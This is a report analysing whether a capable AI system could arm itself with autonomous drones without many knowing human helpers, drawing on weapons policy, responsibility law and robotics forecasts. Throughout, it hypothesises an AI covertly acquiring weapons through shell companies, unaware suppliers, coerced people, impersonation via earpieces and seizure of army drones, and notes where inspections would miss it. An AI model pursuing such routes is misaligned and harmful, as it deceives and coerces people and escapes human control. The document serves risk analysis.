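# Whether an AI Needs Human Help to Build and Use Autonomous Weapons, and Who Is Responsible If It Does

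## What counts as an autonomous weapon, an accomplice and responsibility

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The US Navy has had a gun that can do this since 1980, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now giving small, cheap drones some of the same ability. Most public debate is about what armies should let such weapons do. A newer question is whether an AI system could acquire them for its own purposes, or would always need people to build, deliver and activate them. If it does need people, they could refuse to help, and those who help may share the blame.

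Suppose a capable AI, meaning a general AI system that can plan and carry out long projects through computers, has a plan that requires a thousand armed drones. The AI can write the software and place the orders. Without robots, it can't do physical work, so people would have to assemble, move, arm and launch the drones. A human helper is anyone whose work the AI needs to carry out the plan.

Flying the drones also takes people, at least today. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission uses three to six people to hit a target with one small drone. They include a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. At that rate, a thousand drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, though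 one crew can fly many drones in turn. Software could in principle take over most of these jobs, but not the engineer's, which involves physically handling the drone.

### The weapon and its operator

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon resemble the one the US military uses. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". To engage a target is to attack it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has picked. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so a drone that hunts for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

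This wording covers more than people tend to expect, including mundane systems that have existed for decades, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, stresses. But some writers assume it covers more than it does. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a legal commentary, gives the Bullfrog as an example of autonomous hardware. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Under the directive, a weapon can do both and still be semi-autonomous, provided that an operator chooses the target. States have not agreed on a definition either, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.

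Whether the thousand drones count as an autonomous weapon depends largely on the word "operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the department dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the directive that year, but the department's glossary still defines an operator as a person. An AI system that steers drones from a distance is therefore not an operator. If it picks the targets, no operator has picked them, and the drones and the AI together fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if each drone is as simple as a remote-controlled toy. CSIS reach a similar conclusion from the military side, and want the department to state explicitly that software which selects targets and commands weapons is itself an autonomous weapon, because officials still tend to look only at the drone or the missile. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*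 (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update.

The directive may change. In June 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), written about three weeks after the 90-day deadline, still used the 2023 text.

Writers often sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can or does intervene after the weapon is activated.

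One weapon can occupy more than one of these positions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains how sailors use the Phalanx, a large rapid-fire gun that protects ships against missiles and aircraft. Normally a sailor controls the gun directly, which puts a human in the loop. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the sailor switches on an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than a human could. A human is on the loop as long as the sailor stays at the controls, ready to stop the gun. If the sailor walked away and left the gun in automatic mode, the human would be out of the loop.

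Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, thinks it may be time to abandon this vocabulary. In his view, it suggests constant supervision that even ordinary guided weapons do not get. Nobody can overrule some missiles after launch, so people exercise their judgment earlier, when they authorise force and decide to fire. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, a Defense Department official still uses the vocabulary, citing the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the directive, which supports Horowitz's position.

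The department does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to add detail in a draft bill, which would require that humans be able to supervise a system and stop its attacks, and that the system record how it selected its targets.

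The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe a human's role only after a weapon is switched on, so they matter less for an AI trying to obtain drones than the attention they get suggests. A drone with a human out of the loop still comes from a factory, and in Horowitz's examples a commander also authorised its use and an operator launched it.

### From design to upkeep

A weapon goes through roughly seven stages, each of which involves some work done on a computer and some physical work done by people or robots.

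| Stage | Work through a computer | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawings, software, simulation | Building and handling prototypes |
| Sourcing | Finding suppliers, ordering, paying | Extracting materials, making and packing parts |
| Manufacture | Scheduling, controlling automated machines, reading inspection data | Setting up and repairing machines, much of the assembly |
| Testing | Planning trials, analysing results | Preparing the site, setting up and recovering the weapon |
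| Transport | Booking freight, filling in customs forms | Loading, driving, unloading |
| Activation | Planning the mission, sending the order to start | Arming the weapon and placing it for launch |
| Upkeep | Diagnosing faults, updating software, ordering spares | Inspecting, charging, replacing parts |

The division is rough, because factories differ in how much they automate and some forecasters expect robots to take over all the manual work. Still, it roughly shows where a capable AI would need the most help. Design is already largely computer work. Upkeep is easy to forget, but it is mostly manual and continues for as long as the AI wants to be able to use the drones.

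People do some of the work because rules require it, not because the task can't be done without them. Wood and Hamilton distinguish three checks that the US military makes on its weapons, and each check puts informed people in a position to say no. Lawyers ask whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials ask whether the system meets the department's policy, once before formal development and again before fielding, and the directive requires three of them to approve each time. Testers establish what the weapon can do.

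How much of an obstacle this would be depends on the route. An AI that built drones in secret would skip the lawyers and senior officials. One that worked through an army would have to get past both, although the Department of Defense lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Testing is harder to avoid on either route. Wood and Hamilton point out that even a small change to the data or the training process can noticeably shift how a machine-learning system behaves, so an AI that wanted its drones to hit the right targets would have its own reasons to test them.

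### Four kinds of helper

People can do the same job on the same drone but differ in what they know about the project and whether they help willingly. A knowing helper, or accomplice, understands what the work is for and does it anyway. An unaware helper does a needed task without knowing its purpose, like a machinist who fills an order for brackets or a driver who delivers sealed crates. A coerced helper acts under a threat, for instance because the AI has obtained something that could ruin them. The fourth kind of helper is an institution, such as an army or a company, that hands over control of weapons or factories it already has.

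These categories overlap. A coerced driver who knows what is in the crates is also an accomplice, although the threat affects how much blame seems fair. A helper who knows she is making weapons still counts as unaware if she does not know what they are for. For example, a worker at a drone factory may believe the drones are for her country's army when they are really for an AI with its own plans.

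The institutional case differs most from the others, because the AI could skip nearly every stage before activation. Armies are buying drones in large numbers, along with software to coordinate them. CSIS expects such software eventually to make every decision from detecting a target to choosing the weapon. If an army gave a capable AI that role, the AI would have its thousand drones without ordering any parts. Many people would have knowingly built weapons for the army, but perhaps none of them would have meant to arm an AI.

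The claim that some human must take part is often confused with the stronger claim that many informed humans must take part, enough that the project would fail if they refused. People who argue that an AI cannot arm itself sometimes give evidence for the first claim and then draw conclusions that follow only from the second.

The manual work at each stage is good evidence that some human must take part, for as long as robots cannot do all of it. It shows much less about how many of those humans must know what they are helping to build. Brackets and batteries have plenty of innocent uses, and a freight company does not normally ask what its customers are planning. If a handful of accomplices and a few hundred unaware suppliers could do the work, an AI would still need human help, but not from many people who knew its purpose. Horowitz's point that a human always authorises the use of force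 does not show that many people must knowingly help either. It describes how the US military has chosen to organise itself, and one willing commander could give the authorisation.

The number of people an AI needs matters for safety. If it needs thousands who understand what they are doing, they may refuse, as an army may refuse its commander. An AI that needs only one person can look anywhere in the world for somebody who is willing, gullible or frightened.

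### Kinds of responsibility and the conditions for blame

"Responsible" has several meanings. A person is causally responsible for a harm if something they did helped cause it, whatever they knew at the time. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it. They are criminally responsible if a court may convict and punish them for it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains that the statute of the International Criminal Court requires both a guilty act and a guilty state of mind. Civil responsibility is a legal duty to compensate the victim. A country bears state responsibility when international law attributes a wrongful act to it.

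Someone can bear one of these kinds of responsibility without the others. The driver with the sealed crates is causally responsible for what the drones later do, but probably not responsible in any other sense. A company may owe compensation even if none of its staff committed a crime, and a state may be responsible for an attack even if no court could convict an individual.

Moral or criminal blame usually requires that a person knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and could have done something about it. Command responsibility, the legal rule that makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, has the same two conditions. According to the Lieber Institute, the commander must have had effective control and must have known, or had reason to know, that violations were likely.

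Proposals for autonomous weapons rest on the same two ideas, knowledge and human control. In April 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons called on states to ensure that people can anticipate a weapon's effects, deactivate it in time and confine it to a defined area, according to JURIST. The chair also wanted to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission.

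A person can have control without knowledge. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated enemy fighters in the same direction, and Ramos authorised his men to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He certainly had control, but whether he was also to blame depends on whether he should have doubted the information he was given. An officer can accept responsibility for a decision without settling that question.

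A Defense Department official quoted by NOTUS places responsibility for lawful use of AI with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Operators then know who will have to answer for a mistake, but they don't gain any more knowledge of the system or control over it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether there can be a "responsibility gap", where blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for it.

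The accomplice who arms the thousand drones has knowledge and control. The unaware driver could have refused the job but had no reason to, while the coerced driver may have had good reason to refuse but no safe way to do so. Responsibility is harder to assign in institutions, where knowledge and control may be split between people. The official who signs the contract may never learn what the software can do, and the engineer who knows may have no say in whether the army switches it on.

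## The case that an AI cannot arm itself without people

If a capable AI needs people to assemble, move and launch its drones, people may be able to stop it by refusing. The argument for this view has five steps:

1. Weapons in dangerous numbers come out of an industrial chain of mines, parts suppliers, factories, test sites, transport and maintenance.
2. Robots cannot do every step in that chain.
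3. So people must do some of the steps.
4. People can notice what they are helping to make and refuse to go on, and inspectors can visit the places where they work.
5. So people remain the limiting factor, meaning the input whose shortage sets how much the AI can do.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so three claims still need evidence: that weapons require industry, that robots can't run all of that industry, and that people would notice and refuse. Most writers defend one or two of these claims and assume the rest.

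### Whether weapons require industry

A hobbyist can build one drone at home, so the claim that drones require industry is about building them in large numbers. A thousand drones need thousands of motors and batteries, which somebody has to make.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, reached a similar view about human extinction. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes how a three-person team studied whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They concluded that the AI would need control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the infrastructure for making chemicals. Arming itself with a thousand drones is a much less ambitious goal for an AI, but the drones also depend on physical systems.

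Weapons require industry, but an AI may not have to build that industry itself. Like any other customer, it could order from existing manufacturers without owning a factory. It could also take over drones that an army has already bought.

Some people think an AI could do without factories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, has described a way to do this with self-replicating nanotechnology, molecular-scale machines that build copies of themselves. In this scheme, an AI with internet access orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades somebody to mix them. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds better machines, and soon the AI no longer needs human industry.

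*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that his account leaves out the research. Nobody knows enough about nanomachines to design a new kind that works the first time, and even a superintelligent AI can't learn how they behave without data. It would need good laboratories to run experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how each one failed. People run those laboratories, so the AI would again need skilled human help.

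The essay argues against several possible ways round this. Engineers often design a circuit board that works at the first attempt because they build it from chips they understand very well, but nanotechnology has no such parts yet. Simulation would not remove the need for experiments. Although physicists know the relevant laws, nobody can calculate the behaviour of a large system directly from them, so researchers rely on approximations that they check against measurements. Living cells already copy themselves, but making them communicate and run software together would also take a lot of research. The AI could not easily disguise the experiments as something else, because most of the data it needs would come only from work on nanomachines.

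Yudkowsky answered that in 2008 people had used similar reasoning to tell him that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could not work out how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, which is far from a superintelligence, has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins. Another reader pointed out that an AI would need detailed simulations only for the basic components. Chip designers likewise model a transistor closely and then treat it as a simple part in a larger circuit. A third noted that AlphaFold 2 still makes mistakes, and that these would accumulate in a design that had to work the first time.

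AlphaFold 2 is a good reason not to be too confident about what simulation can't do. But it learned from a large database of protein shapes that people had measured in laboratories, and there is no such database for nanomachines.

The history of the field also supports the essay's argument. In the 2000s a small group of researchers planned to build objects out of diamond-like material, a few atoms at a time, and hoped to have commercial "nanofactories" by 2030. They published about a dozen theoretical papers, some of which modelled in detail the tip of a tool that would place pairs of carbon atoms. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham then tried the experiments. After ten months they had a few blurry images of a diamond surface, and they switched to silicon, which is easier to work with. Preparing the diamond and repairing the microscope's tip were extremely slow, and the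 theorists' calculations did not cover these difficulties. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's route, because his begins with proteins, but it suggests how much an AI might have to learn by trial and error.

The essay claims only that its objection will hold for several years, and it lists better robots and more automated factories among the things that could change this. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the science, his scheme still needs human help, though only from firms that fill orders and one person who mixes the proteins without knowing what the mixture is for.

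### What robots still cannot do

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated the limits of robots and the prospect of self-sufficient AI in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra uses "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems and supporting industry that could keep running and growing if every human died. She thinks this will more likely than not exist within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Lee's reasons for expecting a long wait also suggest that making weapons will continue to require people.

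One reason an AI would need people is that robots break. Lee writes that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying, however well it works in between. Lee's view comes partly from watching Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots already worked well six years before the debate, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs, maintenance labour and thin profit margins.

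Recent experience in China supports Lee on durability. In *人形机器人的寿命短板*, an article about how quickly humanoid robots wear out, Peng (2026) quotes a head of robot development who says that leading brands of robot hand last about a month at warehouse pace. Another company's hands broke after roughly 50 lifts of a five-kilogram load, though they were cheap and the supplier called the case atypical.

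Lee's next reason is the human hand, which has a large number of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, which is harder for robots than dancing, though people find dancing harder. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more pessimistic, arguing in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that the present generation of humanoid robots will never become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that investors are spending to train them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, said part of the argument is that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they have no data to train a robot on. Collier added that other people think robots could manage with different senses, much as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras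 that are worse than eyes.

Cotra suspects that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do, in which case better AI would solve much of the problem. Lee concedes that robots with bad hands could still do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable, although someone might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* (Wang, 2026) reports that competition among Chinese suppliers is pushing down the price of dexterous hands, but that developers have yet to prove the hands can do industrial work reliably and at a competitive cost.

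Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan, Lee argues, know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this sort of knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that companies will try, but thinks the routine tasks in chip plants are probably automated already, leaving the ones that are hardest to teach.

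Finally, Lee expects companies to keep choosing simple, specialised robots over humanoid ones, and to pay people to do the last one per cent of each job, such as bringing the parts, unloading the truck or fixing the robot when it stops. If a robot does 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine to do the rest. People who climb telephone poles or run cables through crawl spaces also work in many different places, so one small group of workers in one place could not replace them all.

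This is roughly how factories use humanoid robots now. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that separate pieces of fabric and feed them to sewing machines. The general manager of the company that makes them, who has little reason to understate what the company's products can do, says that they are good at single tasks but cannot yet handle a whole production line without human help.

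Cotra does not dispute any of this as a description of the present. In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she observed that removing every human from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Farm machinery lets one person grow far more than a medieval peasant could, but it would sit idle with nobody to operate it. Coming from someone who expects self-sufficient AI fairly soon, this is strong support for the claim that people must do some of the work. It does not show how few people would be enough, because it covers only the case where there are none.

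A bigger problem with applying Lee's reasons to weapons is that self-sufficiency is a much harder goal than getting armed. An AI that had to survive without humans would need to run its own chip plants, so the unwritten knowledge of Taiwanese technicians would be a serious obstacle. An AI that wants a thousand drones can buy the chips, along with copper from the mine in Chile, and the workers who produced them won't know or care who the customer is. Lee makes a good case that the world economy will need human workers for a long time, but the AI would depend on those workers only as any other buyer of manufactured goods does.

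### Whether people would notice and refuse

The need for human workers limits an AI only if enough of them would refuse to do the work, or if somebody else would stop them. Otherwise, an AI with money could hire workers just as it could buy batteries for its drones. The conclusion that people are the limiting factor therefore depends most on premise 4.

Lucas Pfeifer, who had proposed that countries agree not to build intelligent machines designed to kill people, argued in 2023 that an AI was unlikely to build them in secret. He said it would need some of the most advanced technology available and a sophisticated factory. He thought a factory in a secret location was very unlikely, and one hidden inside a shell company plausible but still unlikely. He also argued that a covert operation is more likely to be discovered the larger it is and the longer it takes. Without existing intelligent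 weapons to seize, an AI would need a bigger and longer operation, so people would be more likely to catch it.

Other sceptics point to practical obstacles. In most developed countries a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the person in charge and hear what the factory is for. Skilled workers would probably figure out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. An uninhabited island would first need a port and an airfield, and the deliveries would attract attention. The AI could instead pay many small workshops around the world, but they could not produce the heavy equipment it would need to win a global war, an objection that is more convincing for tanks than for small drones.

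Pfeifer is right that large, slow operations are harder to hide, but the risk of exposure depends on how many people have something to report. Suppose a company has two thousand employees, and all but five believe that they make drones for spraying crops. The secret is about as safe as any other that five people share, and the other 1,995 employees make the company look more normal. The AI may not need to hide its role either. One reader reminded Pfeifer that NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese company, already had a chatbot as its chief executive. If a capable AI held such a post, employees might carry out its orders because that was their job.

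The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, replied to RAND that an AI would have no need to hurry once people had lost control of it, because they would probably never regain control. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that people could still shut down, which is the case Pfeifer had in mind.

The argument also uses "people" for two groups that may not overlap. Premise 3 is about those who do the work, and premise 4 is about those who notice what is going on and refuse. The conclusion follows only if they are the same people. Unaware helpers, such as the machinist with the order for brackets, do necessary work but have no reason to object to it, so the argument fails for them no matter how many the AI needs.

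Some jobs are harder to disguise. A person who fits an explosive charge to a drone knows it is a weapon, and a person who launches it can usually see roughly where it is going. People would be most likely to refuse at these points, and their refusal would do the most good. But a soldier may do both jobs believing that the orders come from a human commander, and a coerced helper may understand everything and still be too frightened to refuse.

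Lee's argument is mostly about motors, fingers and mines, but it also depends on whether people would agree to work for an AI. Cotra asked whether an AI could get by much sooner if it could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces. Lee said that with willing people, an AI could run a whole society at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything humans do. He didn't think people would put up with this, and he hoped they wouldn't. People would also need to know what they were agreeing to, and an AI speaking through an earpiece could claim to be anyone.

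Vermeer allows that an AI might be able to win human cooperation. Scientific American lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: that objective, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without them afterwards. The team thought the plan would fail if any one of these were missing, but that somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. An AI whose only goal was to arm itself would not need the ability to carry on without humans.

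Inspection is the part of premise 4 that could still work when the helpers know nothing, because an inspector can ask questions a machinist wouldn't think to ask. Pfeifer concluded from his argument that governments should regulate weapons manufacturers better and examine them more closely. This would make a shell company riskier to run, but looking at the factory would not be enough, because a drone made for an army and a drone made for an AI can be identical. The inspector would have to find out who the customer is and whether the customer exists. A company that claims to make crop sprayers might not be on the inspector's list. Suppliers of explosives may be a better place to look, since they have fewer customers and far fewer with harmless purposes.

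Pfeifer also suggested that banks check in person who owns each account, which would make it harder for an AI to pay anyone. The AI would then need a human to open an account for it, and that person might believe they were working for an ordinary company.

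## The case that the need for people is temporary

Even if an AI needs human workers today, that may change. Companies are trying to automate mines, factories and warehouses to save money, and once a job is automated, there is no worker who could refuse to do it. Forecasters disagree by decades about how soon automation could end an AI's need for people.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

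In January 2026 people were arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed. Cotra thought the term was too vague to argue over and proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone. To qualify, an AI population would have to be able to keep copying itself indefinitely, starting with the chips, power plants and robots that people had left behind.

To stay switched on, AI systems would need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace power plants, cables and buildings as they wear out. To grow, the AI systems could at first run more copies on the same chips by training smaller models or writing more efficient code. After that they would need more hardware, so they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources to house and run the chips. Over the long run they would also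 have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI that could build and repair power plants with robots might not have the robots when it needed them if people were still doing that work. The forecast therefore depends on how fast companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. Cotra expects adoption to be fast. She thinks that once AI can handle every step of its own production, AI companies, chip plants and the firms that equip chip plants will race to use it because it will be quicker and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and people in it like new technology, AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can, and a company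 with slow suppliers could take over their work.

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Cotra expects AI to automate AI research before it automates physical work. She says a sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce something, however little, with no people at all. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way, as they now do in chess. In April 2026 she thought AI research was very close to adequacy, with parity perhaps a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. An AI this capable could probably learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mostly be making enough robots and installing the AI in enough places. Someone who doubts that AI will soon do its own research therefore has much less reason to accept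 her dates for robots.

### The forecasts

Cotra and Lee forecast the same milestone, so their disagreement is unusually easy to interpret. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast from late November, adds two more forecasters: Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
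|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by early 2031, more likely than not by early 2036 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% by 2046, median about 2076, 10 to 20% never |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's date is about how intelligent AI will be, so it does not contradict Lee's. An AI could be superintelligent in 2027 and still depend on people to repair its power plants.

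Cotra and Lee's disagreement is also mostly about the physical world. According to Cotra, Lee wrote that AI might well be smart enough to be self-sufficient within ten years but would not have enough physical bodies to operate. Lee's doubts are about durable robots, good robot hands and unwritten know-how. Cotra expects robots and software to advance together. She also thinks a second route is possible, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research that produces tiny self-copying machines. Lee thinks that route could itself take decades.

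Lee and Cotra would largely watch the same evidence. Lee said rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even unimpressive ones, would suggest he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made very few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra would predict a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if automation stopped taking over more of the work of making and powering chips.

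### How many people it would still need

Complete independence is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones will probably matter more for policy. The main one concerns how many living people an AI population needs to keep going. She guesses that it would need tens of millions today, and Lee agreed, though neither had counted. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, and track how many people it needs over time.

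An AI could not bribe or threaten tens of millions of people one by one. Cotra argued that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of "coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious part of the risk of an AI takeover.

Cotra suggested people with cameras on their heads and earpieces to find out how soon that could happen. She asked Lee to imagine an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people following instructions. Lee thought such a society would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand bodies were enough, he said, the AI could already manage with robots that broke down every week, because it could keep replacing them. Cotra then explained that she meant millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining odd jobs. Lee still said that would not be enough, because the odd jobs are so widely scattered. He was not sure whether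 they would take millions of people or hundreds of millions.

Earpieces could also make it matter less when somebody refuses. A chip plant may depend on a few hundred technicians with rare skills, and if they all walked out, the plant might stop even if the AI had millions of other people working for it. If the AI could talk anyone through the job, it could replace whoever left. So an AI that needs a million interchangeable people may be harder to stop than one that needs a thousand specialists. Cotra lists expertise as something to forecast separately, and a headcount alone would not measure it.

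### Thirteen doublings

How quickly robots could take over the remaining work depends heavily on how quickly companies can make them. Suppose companies make 10,000 humanoid robots in 2026, a round number Cotra used in the debate, and that robots could stand in for people once output reached 100 million a year. Output would have to grow 10,000-fold, which takes a little over 13 doublings.

| Doublings | Robots made that year | Year, if output doubles every year | Year, if it doubles every two years |
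|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2026 | 2026 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2030 | 2034 |
| 7 | 1.3 million | 2033 | 2040 |
| 10 | 10 million | 2036 | 2046 |
| 13 | 82 million | 2039 | 2052 |

In both cases, output passes 100 million within a year of the last row. The doubling time matters far more than the starting point or the target. If ten million robots a year were enough, one-year doubling would reach that target only about three years sooner. The starting point is already out of date. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), but starting from that figure removes only about two doublings.

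Lee guessed that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots, which is roughly in line with the faster column. Most of his fifty years must therefore be spent developing a robot worth mass-producing, or on obstacles that more robots would not solve.

The number of robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If output levelled off at 100 million a year and each robot lasted ten years, there would eventually be a billion of them. If each lasted a month, there would be only about eight million at any time, and much of the industry's effort would go into replacing them.

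Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, found that humanoid robot production doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. They think this pace is probably an anomaly, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Across all types of robot, including drones and robot vacuum cleaners, the average doubling time was about three years. At that rate, the 13 doublings would take until the mid-2060s.

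A sudden surge in demand would make production grow faster. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even the low figure is about nine times the table's figure for one-year doubling. The part most likely to limit production is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. The world now makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if nobody else used any. New factories would also take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

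These estimates assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run everything. Building ten million humanoid robots a year would take between 40,000 and 120,000 factory staff, not counting the people who make the parts. That is a small workforce for an industry that could replace millions of workers a year, and the staff would have little reason to think they were helping an AI do without people.

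### An industrial explosion

Some researchers expect the doubling to speed up once robots build robots, which they call an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in Cotra's example with the earpieces. The second phase uses "autonomous replicators", robots and factories that make more robots and factories without human labour. The third is atomically precise manufacturing, which builds things from individual atoms and molecules. They discuss a case for physical output eventually doubling every week. At that pace, the 13 doublings would take about three months.

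The first phase could matter more than it seems to, because it needs no robots. One reader of *The industrial explosion*, Forethought's essay on the subject, passed on David Manheim's objection that the essay underestimates the gains from AI-directed labour. The essay seems to assume that workers' abilities follow a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than the average, an AI that could coach everyone to their level would raise output much further. The AI would still depend completely on people during this phase.

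Weekly doubling is much more speculative. The argument for very short doubling times relies on comparisons with living things, and no industry in history has grown nearly that fast. The fastest expansion that Denain and Rivière examined was American synthetic rubber production in the Second World War, which grew less than fivefold a year.

The second phase is easier to quantify. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if it made its own workers and put all its output into expansion. Binder calculates that it could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months. Today people consume about four-fifths of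 output, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories now would be pointless because nobody would be available to staff them.

Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, which is a very large assumption, but no other new technology. The calculation also describes an economy that already has its robots. Growth would be slower during the transition to that economy, with total output taking several years to double and electricity generation taking about four. Factories might hire more people during this boom because there would not yet be enough robots to do the work.

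In reply to people who say that some tasks will resist automation, Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is a good reason to expect rapid growth, but the economy could grow that much without becoming any less dependent on people. Everybody would be doing work that no machine could do, and production would stop if they all refused. Each product would need less human labour, so a thousand drones might take a twentieth of the work they take now.

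Binder expects a fully automated economy to build its weapons without any defence workers. Nobody would be left on the production line to refuse the work, but a company or a government would presumably still own the factories and decide what they made. An AI would then need those owners to hand over control, or a way to take it from them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect a slower change. They call AI transformative and think its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect how fast people and organisations change to limit its effects more than its capabilities do. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents try open-ended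 AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

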